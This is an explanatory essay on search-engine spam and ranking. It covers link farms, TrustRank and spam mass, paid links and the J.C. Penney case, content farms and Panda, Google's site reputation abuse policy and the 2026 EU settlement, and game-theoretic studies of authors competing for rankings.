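In a ring of link farms, the smallest farm gains the most and the largest loses by joining, so the largest farm's owner might leave or charge the others to keep it in. Rings are also hard to police, because hobby sites had long linked to each other in rings for their visitors' convenience. Google's current spam policies prohibit only "excessive" link exchanges and partner pages that exist just for cross-linking.

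Search Engine Roundtable's *Link Spam Alliances Paper Shows Old School Techniques* argued that this analysis was already out of date because good link spammers no longer connected their pages to each other. Instead, they got links from as many pages as they could, without worrying much about each page's PageRank. The writer had read only the start of the paper, and Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina do cover irregular farms. But a spammer who can easily get thousands of outside links has less need for a farm of any shape.

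Comment spam is the easiest way for spammers to get links. A program posts a harmless remark on a blog or forum with a link to the spammer's site. A "honey pot" takes more effort. The spammer publishes something useful, such as a copy of some software documentation, and hides links in it to the site they want to promote. Other people then link to the documentation and unknowingly raise that site's score. Spammers also buy expired domains that other sites still link to. Google's examples include casino pages on the former site of an elementary school.

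Finally, a site owner can pay for links with money, free products or services. A paid link may come from a real site with readers, so it doesn't have to look like part of a link farm. The buyer can often choose the link's text as well. Google credits that text to the page the link points to, so a paid link with the text "cheap area rugs" can raise the page's relevance score for searches about rugs. The link also raises the page's PageRank, which applies to every search.

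### J.C. Penney

In February 2011 the *New York Times* reported that paid links were helping the American department store J.C. Penney to rank at or near the top of Google for a wide range of product searches, including "skinny jeans", "area rugs", "grommet top curtains" and "samsonite carry on luggage". The Drum's *New York Times exposes JC Penney’s Google search secrets* (2011) cites a study by the advertising network Chitika, which found that the top result got 34% of Google's traffic on average, about twice as much as the second. The published rankings don't show how much of J.C. Penney's success came from PageRank and how much from the words of the links.

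The newspaper took its findings to Google, which confirmed that the links broke its rules. At 7pm on a Wednesday, Penney ranked first for "living room furniture", and by 9pm it ranked 68th. On another query it fell from first to 71st in two hours. Matt Cutts, the head of Google's webspam team, wrote that Google's algorithms "had started to work" and that the company had also taken manual action, according to Search Engine Land's *New York Times Exposes J.C. Penney Link Scheme*. A drop that fast on several queries looks more like the result of the manual action than of the algorithms. Google had already found three earlier violations involving the store's site, so neither its algorithms nor its previous responses had stopped the practice.

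Penney said it hadn't known about the links and fired its search consultants, SearchDex. The penalty was temporary. Search Engine Land's *90 Days Later, J.C. Penney Regains Its Google Rankings* found the store back on the first page for six of the queries and on the second page for three more, but still outside the top 50 for "furniture". The paid links the newspaper had listed were gone by then. The store probably had other reasons to rank well, and the links had moved it from a good position to the best one.

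### TrustRank

Checking sites by hand is slow, so Gyöngyi and colleagues designed TrustRank to extend a few human judgments to the whole web. It relies on the observation that good sites seldom link to spam. TrustRank adapts a variant of PageRank that Brin and Page described in 1998, sending the random jumps only to "seed" sites that a person has checked. Trust then flows along links as PageRank does, and it weakens with distance from the seeds because the damping factor removes 15% at each step.

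The effect on a farm follows from the same algebra. Farm pages no longer get a minimum score from random jumps, so the term with k disappears:

t = x/(1 − d²)

Here t is the target's trust and x is the trust that reaches it from outside. Extra farm pages no longer help the spammer, but the multiplier of 3.6 remains, and one page that links back is enough to get it. A comment or paid link on a trusted site is therefore still valuable.

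To choose the seeds, the researchers looked for sites from which trust could reach as much of the web as possible. They ran PageRank with all the links reversed, which gives high scores to sites that link to many others. Many of the top-scoring sites were spam, because some spammers had copied an entire web directory, links included. The researchers took the top 25,000 sites, kept the roughly 7,900 that appeared in a major directory, examined the first 1,250 of those by hand and accepted 178. Each accepted site had to be free of spam and clearly controlled by an institution, such as a government body, a university or a company, so that it was unlikely to deteriorate soon.

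"Combating Web Spam with TrustRank" tested its method by dividing sites into 20 groups by PageRank, each with 5% of the total score, and sampling 50 sites from each group. Of these 1,000 sites, 748 were usable, and 135 of those were spam. The paper then regrouped the sites by TrustRank, keeping the group sizes the same. The top five TrustRank groups contained almost no spam. In the ninth and tenth PageRank groups, half of the usable sites were spam. Spam sites from the second PageRank group fell by seven groups on average under TrustRank, while good sites mostly stayed where they were.

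TrustRank worked less well further down the ranking. Keeping only the top ten TrustRank groups would have raised the share of good sites in the sample from 82% to 86%, but it would have lost 45% of the good sites. More than a third of the 31 million sites had no incoming links and so got no trust. These sites already ranked low, which limits the harm, but an honest new site starts in the same position as a spam site. The first author also made all the judgments alone, after learning the work by watching experts at a search company.

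The choice of seeds matters too, since TrustRank favors the parts of the web that its seeds link to. In 2006, *Topical TrustRank* divided the seeds by topic and calculated trust separately for each topic. This reduced spam among the top-ranked sites by up to 43.1% compared with ordinary TrustRank.

Google may now use something similar to TrustRank. The Justice Department's notes of the call with Kim mention "distance from a known good source", which would fit that method well. Kim did not explain how Google chooses its sources or measures the distance.

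### Finding the farms

An engine can also try to find and remove farms. Programs build most large farms and tend to leave regular patterns. One method flags pages when far too many of them have exactly the same number of links. Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina report that most of the pages it finds are spam, but that it often misses the irregular farms that more skilled spammers use. Another method looks for groups of pages that keep most of their PageRank among themselves, but it also picks up blogs that often link to each other.

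Their own method, spam mass, asks how much of a site's PageRank depends on pages that nobody has vouched for. It calculates PageRank twice, once normally and once with random jumps only to pages known to be good. If the two scores are p and p′, the relative spam mass is

(p − p′)/p

Suppose a target page has a farm of 1,000 pages and receives 50/N of PageRank from outside, all of it originating from good pages. Its normal score is about 640/N, but it would be 180/N without the farm's random jumps. Its spam mass, the share of its score that depends on those jumps, is therefore 0.72. In a trial on the AltaVista index, the method flagged about 25,000 of the 31 million sites, and around 95% of those were targets of very large farms.

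That is a low rate of false alarms, but the trial looked for the most extreme cases. A spammer can lower a site's spam mass by getting links from good pages. If the target in the example received 500/N from good pages instead of 50/N, its spam mass would fall to 0.20 even though the farm was still there. Links bought from reputable sites would raise the target's score and also make the farm harder to find. An honest site could have a high spam mass if the pages that link to it are missing from the list of good ones.

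### Links that don't count

In January 2005, Google, Yahoo and Microsoft's MSN announced support for rel="nofollow", a label that website owners could add to a link so that search engines would give the linked page no ranking credit for it. Blog software could add the label automatically to every link in a comment, so those links earned no ranking credit. Google's current policies apply the same idea to advertising by allowing site owners to sell links as long as they label them "nofollow" or "sponsored".

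The label works only if the owner of the linking page uses it. Bloggers have good reason to, since comment spam is a nuisance, but people who sell links for their effect on rankings don't, because the label removes the effect the buyer is paying for. Posting comments also costs a spammer almost nothing, so a campaign can pay off even if only a small share of blogs leave their links unlabeled. Labeling every comment link also discards good evidence, such as a knowledgeable reader's link to a better explanation.

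### Penalties or discounts?

Under Google's current policies, a site that breaks the rules may rank lower or disappear from the results. Automated systems find most violations, and human reviewers can impose a "manual action", which the owner can ask Google to reconsider after fixing the problem. A penalized site can lose the traffic it gained from fake links and also traffic it would have had without them.

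Google automated much of this in April 2012 with an update called Penguin, which demoted sites that appeared to be using link schemes. Even after its owner removed the bad links, a site might not recover until Penguin next ran, which sometimes took more than a year. In September 2016, Google made Penguin part of its main ranking system, where it ran continuously, and said Penguin would now discount spam links instead of demoting the whole site.

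Penalizing sites that buy links can deter cheating even when detection is far from perfect, while only ignoring the links may not. Suppose paid links cost $10,000 and bring in $100,000 if Google doesn't notice them, and that it notices 80% of the time. If Google simply ignores the links it catches, the buyer still makes an average profit of $10,000 (20% of $100,000, minus the cost). If getting caught also costs the buyer $50,000 in lost traffic, the buyer loses $30,000 on average.

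But a site owner doesn't control who links to the site. A competitor could spend the same $10,000 on bad links to it, and make them so obvious that Google is almost sure to notice. If Google penalized the site for them, the victim would lose close to $50,000. If Google ignored the links, the victim would lose nothing, and if Google failed to notice them, they might help the victim. Penalties also hurt honest owners whose links look suspicious, or whose consultants bought links without telling them, as Penney said had happened.

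In October 2012, six months after launching Penguin, Google introduced a tool for "disavowing" links, which let site owners list links they wanted Google to ignore. Victims could now defend themselves, but they had to find the bad links first, and spammers could use the same tool to clean up after getting caught. The tool is mostly unnecessary when Google discounts bad links itself. But discounting deters spammers less, since they lose only what they spent on the links and can try again with different ones.

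## How did content farms and rented reputation exploit site-wide scores?

Ignoring bad links doesn't help against a site that earns a good score honestly and then publishes whatever pays. Every page on a site inherits the site-wide quality score, including one that went up an hour ago. Google tells site owners that it generally assumes a new page is similar in quality to the other pages on its domain. This assumption makes sense because a search engine has almost no data on a new page but may have a lot on the newspaper or university that published it. But it also lets the owner of a well-regarded domain give any page a high static score just by publishing it there.

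A link farm of 1,000 pages raises the score of one page. With a site-wide score, one good reputation can raise 1,000 pages.

### Fifty cents an article

Content farms made a business of this in the late 2000s. The notes of engineer HJ Kim's call, a trial exhibit on the Justice Department's website, record his recollection that the farms paid students 50 cents an article and produced thousands of articles on each topic. He was recalling events from some 17 years earlier, but journalists at the time described the same business. WNYC Studios, in a segment on Google's Matt Cutts, said that farms typically paid freelancers "piddling sums" for articles and videos on whatever was popular in Google searches. Demand Media, which owned the how-to site eHow, produced thousands of articles a day this way, according to the Mail & Guardian's *Google demotes ‘low-quality’ websites in search overhaul* (2011).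 Investors valued the company at more than $1.5 billion when it went public.

A cheap article needs far less traffic to make a profit than an expensive one. Suppose each visit to a page brings in half a cent from advertising, an invented figure. An article that cost 50 cents pays for itself after 100 visits, while one that cost $200 needs 40,000. Few topics attract 40,000 searches, but a great many attract 100, so a farm could make money on questions that no careful writer could afford to answer. It also risked little on any one article, since a thousand articles on a topic cost $500 and a few popular ones could pay for the rest.

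Those visits depended on ranking well. A 50-cent article on a new site would have had no links or reputation, but on a large, established site it started with the site's reputation. It also scored well on relevance, because the farm chose the search term first and then ordered an article to match. Nobody outside Google can tell how much of the farms' traffic came from reputation and how much from relevance. On obscure questions, where few other pages competed, relevance alone may have been enough.

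Spam filters of the time didn't help much, because the articles were readable and mostly on topic. Amit Singhal, the Google engineer who had worked on document length in the 1990s, partly blamed Google's new indexing system, Caffeine. He said it had let Google crawl much faster and so take in more bad pages along with the good, according to McGee's *Google Speaks More About The Farmer Update, AKA Panda Update*. The spam team had already dealt with "random gibberish", and what remained looked more like ordinary prose but was shallow.

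### Panda

On February 24, 2011, Google announced a ranking change that would demote low-quality sites, meaning sites that copied from others or were "just not very useful". According to Google's *Finding more high-quality sites in search* (2011), the change noticeably affected 11.8% of queries and at first applied only in the United States. Google did not name its targets, but the Los Angeles Times' *Google changes search formula to push down ‘low-quality’ sites* (2011) connected the change to content farms such as eHow. People in the search business called it the Farmer update, while Google called it Panda internally.

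In April, Google (2011) extended Panda to English-language users everywhere. It also added some data on which sites users had blocked, and reached more little-visited sites. Those additions affected about 2% of US queries. In August, Google's *High-quality sites algorithm launched in additional languages* (2011) reported that Panda affected 6% to 9% of queries in most other languages. These percentages measure how much Panda changed the results, not whether it improved them.

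How do you measure the quality of a site automatically? Google began by asking people. It had outside testers answer questions about sites, McGee notes, and in May it published a list of 23 questions of the kind its engineers had in mind. Google's *More guidance on building high-quality sites* (2011) includes these:

- Would you trust the information presented in this article?
- Would you be comfortable giving your credit card information to this site?
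- Was the article edited well, or does it appear sloppy or hastily produced?
- Would you expect to see this article in a printed magazine, encyclopedia or book?

A tester could answer 21 of the 23 questions without knowing what the user searched for. The other two are whether the page adds value compared with others in the results and whether the tester would trust the site on a health-related query.

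Testers couldn't visit the whole web, so Google needed an algorithm to predict how they would judge sites they hadn't seen. Google kept the algorithm's signals secret to make them harder to game. Its engineers probably built Panda by regression on raters' labels and other data, the method Kim described for most signals. If so, Panda was a learned model of human judgment, much like a reward model, except that it scored sites without using the query. Microsoft's earlier static score, fRank, was also a learned model of human judgment, but its raters had judged pages as answers to particular searches.

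Such a model has to rely on features a computer can measure, such as the amount of advertising or the share of duplicated text. These features may predict trust well on the sites in the training data. But a site owner can change them by removing half the ads and rewriting the duplicates, while still employing the same students to write the articles.

Google's main public evidence for Panda came from a browser extension it had released the week before, which let users block sites from their results. Panda did not use the extension's data, but the update covered 84% of the several dozen domains that users blocked most. This is decent evidence that Panda found sites people disliked. It is little evidence of how often Panda demoted good sites, since an algorithm that demoted half the web would also have done well by that measure.

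Some sites soon complained that Panda had demoted them unfairly, including Suite101, which had many contributing writers. Google told site owners in general that some of them were blaming Panda for the effects of other changes, of which it had made more than a dozen since February. That may have been true, but owners couldn't check because they couldn't see the score or the signals behind it.

Panda also demoted good pages that shared a site with weak ones. Google warned in May 2011 that low-quality content on part of a site could lower the rankings of the whole site. Suppose, as a simplification, that a site's score is the average quality of its pages, and that a site has 100 good articles of quality 0.9 and 900 thin ones of quality 0.2. Its score is 0.27, so its good articles rank as though they were nearly as bad as the thin ones. If the owner deletes 800 thin pages, the score rises to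 0.55 without any change to the good articles. Google recommended that owners delete weak pages, merge or improve them, or move them to another domain. Moving them would help the good pages even if every weak page stayed online.

### The helpful content system

Google introduced the helpful content system, another site-wide classifier, in August 2022. It lowered the rankings of sites that seemed to have a lot of content written for search engines rather than for people, and the good pages on those sites dropped too.

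Some small publishers say the update ruined them. PPC Land, a trade site that takes their side, describes a meeting at which Google staff acknowledged to a group of independent publishers that the update had unintentionally hurt good sites. Google offered them no compensation and no faster recovery. One product manager had only recently learned what "HCU", the update's usual abbreviation, meant. The account depends on what attendees reported, and publishers who lost traffic had more reason to attend than those who gained it.

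In March 2024 Google absorbed the system into its core ranking. Google (2024) explained that there was "no longer one signal or system" for helpfulness, but a variety of them. It added that its core systems work mainly on individual pages but also use some site-wide signals. A page could therefore still rank higher or lower because of the rest of its site.

### Buying and renting a reputation

When every page is ranked by its site's average quality, bad pages benefit from the good ones and pull the good pages' scores down. If a newspaper with 1,000 pages of quality 0.9 adds 50 casino pages of quality 0.1, the site's average falls only to 0.86. Each casino page then ranks as though its quality were 0.86, while the newspaper's own pages lose about 0.04. A casino company would pay well for that ranking, and the newspaper would lose very little by selling it.

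Google calls this practice site reputation abuse when a page is on the host site mainly to take advantage of the host's ranking signals. The search industry calls it parasite SEO (search engine optimization). Google's examples include an educational site with a page of sponsored payday-loan reviews that a company also distributes to other sites, and a medical site with an advertising page about the "best casinos".

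The March 2024 announcement included a policy against renting out a site's reputation and two related policies. One of these, on expired domain abuse, covers buying a reputation by registering a web address that an organization has let lapse. Affiliate pages, which earn a commission on sales, have appeared on a domain that once belonged to a government agency, and commercial medical products on one that once belonged to a charity. These pages benefit from a score that reflects the previous owner's work, on pages that may no longer exist. Google does allow a new owner to use an old address for an original site that serves its visitors.

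The policy on scaled content abuse covers content farms, defining the abuse as making many pages mainly to manipulate rankings, with little value for users. It replaced a rule against "automatically-generated content", which didn't cover articles written by people, such as the students who wrote for 50 cents. By 2024 Google often couldn't tell whether a person or a program had written a bad article, and the new policy applies either way. A language model can write an article for far less than 50 cents, so the article needs almost no visits to cover its cost. Kim told his interviewers in 2025 that people still complained about quality and that AI was making it worse.

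### Whose page is it?

Most of the argument since then has been about the site reputation policy, because it applies to well-known publishers. Many of them host sections for coupon codes, product reviews and other commercial content that an outside company produces in full or in part. A newspaper that lost one of these sections could lose a noticeable share of its income.

The first version took effect on May 5, 2024. It applied to third-party pages that were meant to manipulate rankings and that the host published "with little or no first-party oversight or involvement", so a host could try to comply by becoming more involved. Google was soon reviewing licensing deals, partial ownership and "white-label" services, in which an outside firm runs a section under the publisher's brand.

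On November 19, 2024, Google's *Updating our site reputation abuse policy* (2024) removed the exception for content supervised by the host. Using third-party content to exploit a site's ranking signals now broke the rules however closely the host supervised it. Google had concluded that no amount of involvement by the host changed the nature of the content or made the tactic fair.

Google's advice on moving a penalized section shows that it objects to the inherited score. Moving the section to another part of the same domain doesn't solve the problem and may count as evasion. Moving it to another established site may get that site into trouble. A new domain with no reputation is much less likely to be a problem, provided the content breaks no other rule, so a coupon page that is spam on a newspaper's site can be acceptable, unchanged, on an unknown one. The publisher must not redirect visitors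 from the old address, and any link to the new site must carry the "nofollow" label.

Google enforced the policy through manual actions against individual sections. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Expands Site Reputation Abuse Enforcement To Europe* (2025) reported that these actions began in the United States in May 2024 and reached Europe in January 2025. One observer reported that nearly all the white-label projects had disappeared from the Italian results.

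In *Google's site reputation abuse policy*, Reeves (2025) collected British publishers' experiences for the Association of Online Publishers, which he runs. Press Gazette, which published his article, lists Forbes, CNN, AP News and the Wall Street Journal among the legitimate publishers penalized. Reeves accepts that the abuse is real and harms searchers but calls the enforcement inconsistent. One member dropped its outside coupon suppliers as soon as Google announced the policy and moved all the work in-house. Google penalized it anyway, and its coupon traffic never recovered.

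Other members canceled or restructured contracts with freelancers, whom Google counts as third parties. Under Google's guidance, freelance work breaks the rules only if there is also an attempt to exploit the site's signals. That doesn't reassure editors much, because a reviewer has to infer why a page is on a site, and the editor learns of the decision when the traffic disappears. Reeves proposed a platform where publishers could tell Google who works on each domain, reasoning that sites with something to hide couldn't fill it in. The responses he collected were anonymous and came from companies with money at stake, so they can't show how often Google got it wrong.

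### The European case

In November 2025 the European Commission opened an investigation under the Digital Markets Act (DMA), the European Union's law for very large online platforms. Its monitoring indicated that Google was demoting news sites that carried content from commercial partners, according to SCL's *European Commission launches investigation into potential Digital Markets Act breach by Google* (2025). The Act's rules for search had applied to Google since March 7, 2024, two days after Google announced the policy.

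JURIST's *EU launches probe into Google’s anti-spam policy* (2025) reports that the investigation concerns Articles 6(5) and 6(12), which require fair and non-discriminatory ranking and fair terms of access for businesses. The Commission thought the policy might interfere with "a common and legitimate way for publishers to monetise their websites". It hoped to finish the investigation within 12 months. DW reported that a breach could cost Google up to 10% of its worldwide annual turnover, or 20% for a repeat offense.

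Google called the investigation misguided. Its *Defending Search users from “Parasite SEO” spam* argued that a payday lender who pays a respected website to publish its pages manipulates the ranking system and deceives searchers, who believe they are dealing with the website. Google said its rules had always banned paying for a better position, and that letting publishers sell theirs would push down honest competitors with their own content. It also said that many smaller creators supported the policy and that site owners could appeal. It noted that a German court had dismissed a similar claim and found the policy valid, reasonable and consistently applied.

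The trade group News Media Europe replied with *Defending news readers from the overreach of Google’s anti-spam policy* (2025), which closely copies Google's post paragraph by paragraph, with the roles reversed. The group argues that sponsored sections are ordinary commercial agreements that pay for reporting when the press is short of money, and that if Google wanted trustworthy results, it would promote professional news sites instead of demoting them. The group also calls the enforcement opaque and says the policy's real purpose is to protect Google's own ranking systems.

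The two sides largely agree that a publisher who hosts such content is selling its reputation, but disagree about whether it is entitled to. News Media Europe writes that the publisher is trying to "monetise its reputation". Reeves compares a newspaper's coupon section to Virgin, which started with records and used its name to move into airlines and hotels. He argues that publishers earned their reputations too, some of them over more than 200 years, and that Google itself used its name to move into phones.

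The comparison works for a section that the newspaper runs and puts its name to, because readers can judge the coupons and think less of the paper if they are useless. It's weaker for a casino page that the site's readers would never come across. In that case the paper is renting out a score that Google calculated from its journalism, and journalism is poor evidence about casinos. Publishers have a stronger argument about power, since Google decides which kind of section it is looking at and they depend on appearing in its results.

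PPC Land complains that small independent sites got only a meeting after losing their traffic to the helpful content update, while the Commission opened an investigation on behalf of large publishers that had lost some commercial pages.

### Separation instead of demotion

In May 2026 Google offered to change its spam policy, and publishers and other interested parties had until the following week to comment, according to The Star's *Google offers changes to spam policy to avert EU antitrust fine* (2026). Google had by then accumulated €9.5 billion in EU competition penalties since 2017, according to The Next Web's *Google offers EU concessions on news-search ranking* (2026). In July the Commission fined Google another €890 million under the same Act, the Digital Markets Act, but for other conduct. The European Commission's *Commission fines Google €890 million for breaches of the Digital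 Markets Act* (2026) says Google favored its own services in search and restricted how app developers direct customers to cheaper offers.

The settlement on spam came on August 28. Since August 30, 2026, manual actions under the site reputation policy have had no effect on results for users in the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Norway and Liechtenstein). Google's *Update to the Site Reputation Policy* (2026) explains that Google may instead separate the affected section of a site from the rest, so that over time it ranks independently. Manual actions continue everywhere else. As Rijo (2026) puts it in *Google drops EEA search penalties under site reputation policy August 30*, the same page can therefore rank in Berlin and vanish in Boston. Rijo describes demotion as intervening against a ranking and separation as withdrawing a subsidy.

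Adding relevance and quality scores shows the difference. Suppose a page in a newspaper's coupon section has a relevance score of 0.60 and the newspaper's quality score is 0.90, for a total of 1.50. A specialist coupon site competing for the same query has a total of 1.10. These numbers, including a demotion of 1.00, are invented.

| Treatment of the coupon page | Total if the section's own quality is 0.20 | Total if the section's own quality is 0.60 |
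|---|---|---|
| Inherits the newspaper's score | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| Manual demotion | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Separation | 0.80 | 1.20 |

Inheritance ranks the newspaper above the specialist and demotion ranks it below, regardless of how good its coupons are. Only separation makes the ranking depend on the section's own quality, but it requires an estimate of that quality. Google lacks such an estimate for new pages, which is why it presumes that they match their domain.

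Google was already separating some sections in November 2024. Its systems treated a section as a standalone site if it was very different from the rest, and Google insisted even then that this was not a demotion. The change in Europe resembles Penguin's switch from penalties to discounts in 2016, and it is a weak deterrent for the same reason. A publisher whose section Google separates loses only an advantage it was never supposed to have. It may also keep that advantage for a while, because Google says on its policy page that a separated section does not immediately lose the main site's signals.

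Google has also changed how it identifies these sections, and the new criteria apply worldwide. Reviewers now ask whether the host contributes enough input, oversight or editing for the content to count as fully integrated with the site. They consider whether the design matches the rest of the site, whether the quality is lower, who takes responsibility for the page, and whether the same text appears elsewhere. No single factor is decisive. In one of Google's examples, a publisher and a specialist firm run a coupon section together. Google would be unlikely to act against it, because the section is easy to reach from the home page, it names the publisher as responsible, and other articles refer to it. Outside the EEA, Google would probably act against an unsigned article about CBD oils that a business publication had copied from a marketplace and had not linked to from anywhere on its site.

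This nearly reversed the November 2024 policy, under which no amount of involvement by the host could excuse third-party content. By August 2026, reviewers looked mainly for that involvement. Publishers got much of the clarity they had asked for, and eligible sites whose appeals fail got a right to mediation. Publishers also got a checklist with some items that are easy to add, such as a matching font and a named editor, though sustained editorial work takes much more effort.

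The Commission welcomed what its spokesman called the "repeal" of the policy, according to *Google changes spam policy in EU to avert antitrust fine* (2026), a Reuters report in The Express Tribune. "Repeal" overstates the change, since the policy still exists in Europe with a different consequence. The spokesman said the Commission would monitor how Google applied the new version. Google remained worried that too broad a reading of the Act could stop it from dealing with real threats to its results. No ruling on the policy had followed by early December 2026.

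### Spam aimed at AI answers

On May 15, 2026, while the European case was open, Google also widened its definition of spam to cover attempts to manipulate the AI-generated responses in Google Search, not only attempts to rank highly. The individual rules on expired domains and scaled content still refer only to manipulating search rankings, although Google reserves the right to act against any kind of spam it detects.

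Rented reputation could be harder to spot in an AI response than in a list of search results. Someone who sees a casino page listed under a hospital's web address can notice the mismatch and choose another link. If an AI response restates what the page says, the reader has to open the source to find out where it came from.

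## What happens to quality when authors keep optimizing for a ranking?

Google acts against content farms and rented sections, but most people who want traffic keep editing their pages to rank higher, and much of that editing breaks no rule. *Stability in Competitive Search with Results Diversification* (2026) separates spam from changes that don't lower a document's quality, and studies only the latter. Such changes can still make a ranking less useful, because a ranking depends on differences between pages.

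Suppose a search engine counts headings to judge how carefully someone made a page, and careful authors happen to use more headings. Three pages start with a quality of 5, 3 and 1 (all the numbers are invented).

| Page | At the start | Everyone copies the top page's headings | Everyone cuts research to add headings |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | quality 5, score 9 | quality 5, score 9 | quality 4, score 12 |
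| B | quality 3, score 6 | quality 3, score 9 | quality 2, score 9 |
| C | quality 1, score 3 | quality 1, score 9 | quality 0, score 6 |

When everyone copies the headings, no page gets worse, but the score no longer separates good pages from bad ones. The engine can recover by finding another signal. If everyone cuts research instead, the score still ranks the pages correctly, but users get worse pages. Re-ranking can't fix this because the better versions no longer exist.

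### Product reviews on Google and Bing

In *Is Google Getting Worse?*, Bevendorff, Wiegmann and colleagues (2024) tracked search results for product reviews for about a year. They collected the top 20 results for 7,392 queries, such as "best headphones" and "best anvils", from Bing, DuckDuckGo and Startpage, which shows Google's results. They started in August 2022 and repeated the collection about every two weeks from late October until September 2023. DuckDuckGo's results were so similar to Bing's that the study in effect compares two engines, Google and Bing.

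The researchers counted the affiliate links on each page and measured features such as its length, headings and vocabulary. For comparison, they ran the same queries on ChatNoir, a research engine that applies BM25 to a fixed collection of popular web pages.

| Source | Pages with affiliate links | Pages that look like reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Google (through Startpage) | 29% | 54% |
| Bing | 42% | 59% |
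| DuckDuckGo | 41% | 59% |
| ChatNoir | 18% | 39% |
| ChatNoir's whole collection | 2.35% | 7% |

The commercial engines returned far more affiliate pages than ChatNoir, which site owners have no reason to optimize for. But part of the difference may be because the commercial engines are better at finding what people want. Someone who types "best headphones" probably wants a review, and reviews tend to contain affiliate links.

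Within the top 20, pages nearer the top had more affiliate links, longer texts and more repetitive wording. The correlation between a result's position and the average number of affiliate links at that position was −0.99. Averaging hides the large differences between individual pages, however, and the number of links on a single page is a weak predictor of its rank.

Google made eleven substantial changes to its ranking during Bevendorff and colleagues' study. The number of links on the most link-heavy pages dropped after the updates of September 2022 and of February and April 2023, but crept up between updates. Spam sites usually disappeared quickly. Some review farms, which publish cheap product lists in bulk, vanished after an update and later came back. The researchers call the effects of Google's updates "noticeable, yet mostly short-lived".

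Even so, Google's results had somewhat less affiliate spam at the end than at the start. Bing started out worse but improved more: the 95th percentile of affiliate links per page fell by almost 70% between February and August 2023. The main evidence for declining quality is that vocabulary became less varied in results from all the engines. The study measured this by dividing the number of different words by the total number of words, a ratio that tends to fall as a text gets longer, even if the writing is just as good. Nobody asked users whether the reviews helped them choose a product. The study therefore doesn't show that either search engines or spammers were clearly winning, and it can't distinguish worse pages from a worse ranking of the same pages.

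In *It's the worst quality results on Google I've seen*, Confino (2024) reports Google's objection that the study looked "narrowly at product review content" and did not reflect the billions of other searches it handles. Google also pointed out that the study had found it improving and ahead of its rivals. Both points are fair, but product reviews are a sensible place to look for problems because a high ranking there earns commissions. Lily Ray, a search marketing executive, told Confino that a 2023 update was meant to promote advice from ordinary people, but spammers exploited it by putting their links on Reddit, LinkedIn and other places it favored.

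Google's own figures are more positive. *New ways we’re tackling spammy, low-quality content on Search* (2024) predicted that Google's March update, together with work since 2022, would reduce low-quality, unoriginal content in results by 40%. In April Google raised the figure to 45%. It did not explain how it measured this or how much such content there was before. A 45% reduction could mean a fall from 20% of results to 11%, or from 2% to 1.1%.

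A later study, *Data Voids and Warning Banners on Google Search* (2025), collected Google results repeatedly and also found that the average quality of the sites in them had improved slightly. The share of queries for which Google showed a low-quality warning fell from 0.021% to 0.015% between the first two collections. Google later seems to have stopped showing these warnings altogether, but probably not because it no longer needed them, so their absence is not evidence of better results.

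Meanwhile, the supply of pages has changed. *SlopShape* (2026) reports that AI-generated text is most common on commercial pages, whose owners have the most to gain from traffic. *GEOHunter* (2026) describes operators who try to get their articles into AI-written answers. They don't need their own site or links, because they can publish on platforms the AI systems already trust. Neither paper measures whether users now get worse results.

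### Students competing for first place

On the live web, researchers can't see what an author was trying to achieve, and the ranking function keeps changing. In *Information Retrieval Meets Game Theory*, Raifer, Raiber and colleagues (2017) avoided both problems by organizing a competition among 52 students. Each student competed on three of the 31 queries, such as "used car parts" or "cheap internet", usually against four others, by writing plain-text documents of up to 150 words. The competition ran for eight rounds, and between rounds the students saw how everyone's documents had ranked and could revise their own. High rankings earned extra credit in an exam.

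The ranker was a standard machine-learned model with 25 features, none of which the students knew. Some measured the match with the query. Others were signs of quality that did not depend on the query, such as the variety of words and the share of common words like "the" and "of". Both tend to be higher in documents that cover a topic broadly.

Authors whose documents kept losing copied the winners. Raifer and colleagues looked at documents that had lost at least four rounds in a row before winning. Over those rounds, a document moved toward the winners on a feature, whether it started above or below them. The same pattern makes winners predictable. A classifier that saw only how documents had changed and how similar they were to the last winner labeled them as winners or losers with 87.8% accuracy, compared with 75.3% for labeling every document a loser.

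Copying the winner is a reasonable strategy if you know only who won. Suppose a document's value on some feature can range from 0 to 1, and the ranking score rises to a single peak and then falls as that value increases. If your document is at 0.3 and the winner is at 0.6, the peak must be above 0.3, because otherwise yours would have scored higher. Moving towards 0.6 might therefore help, but moving down can't. Raifer and colleagues prove that, if every change also carries a small penalty, there is a stable set of strategies in which losers move towards the last winner. The students behaved as if the ranking score had a single peak, although the real ranker's did not.

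Judges found fewer documents relevant in later rounds, partly because of how the competition was designed. The organizers had given students a relevant example for each query, and many submitted it almost unchanged in the first two rounds. From the second round on, the ranker scored documents higher if they differed from the example, and students responded by adding noise and irrelevant material.

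Changes in keyword stuffing suggest more clearly that incentives mattered. Stuffing declined until the fifth round, when the organizers increased the credit for winning and stopped giving any to students ranked below third. It then rose again, although stuffed documents risked losing a place. Winning documents also tended to use a narrower range of words as the rounds went on, even though the ranker used variety as one sign of quality.

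Later work found copying in other settings. In *Competitive Retrieval* (2024), students edited each document to rank for several queries at once, some with AI tools, and again borrowed from earlier winners. *A Multi-Agent Perspective on Modern Information Retrieval* (2025) notes that software agents also copy winners when they compete with people or with each other, which makes documents more alike. The evidence from real web pages is weaker. *Studying Ranking-Incentivized Web Dynamics* (2020) found that changes to these pages partly resembled those in the competitions, but did not prove that the pages' authors were trying to rank for the queries it used.

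### How an accurate ranking can discourage good pages

Search engines normally aim to put the page most likely to be relevant first, a rule known as the probability ranking principle. The rule makes sense for a fixed set of pages, but in *A Game Theoretic Analysis of the Adversarial Retrieval Setting*, Ben Basat, Tennenholtz and Kurland (2017) prove that it can be the wrong rule when authors choose what to write in response to it.

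Suppose two publishers can each write one page, about either headphones or anvils, and both topics are equally popular. The table shows how much a searcher would benefit from each page. The numbers are invented to illustrate the general result.

| Publisher | Headphones | Anvils |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| B | 0.99 | 0.01 |

If the better page always ranks first, A writes about headphones. B can't win there, so it writes a nearly worthless page about anvils. The total benefit to users is 1.01. Users would be much better off if B wrote about headphones and A wrote about anvils, for a total of 1.97. But A won't switch, because it gets 1.00 from writing about headphones and would get only 0.98 from anvils.

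If the engine instead tosses a coin whenever two pages on a topic are almost equally good, B can expect about 0.50 from headphones, compared with 0.01 from anvils. A can then expect only 0.50 from headphones, so it does better by moving to anvils for 0.98. Users get the full 1.97. A rule that can rank a slightly worse page first therefore produces a much better set of pages.

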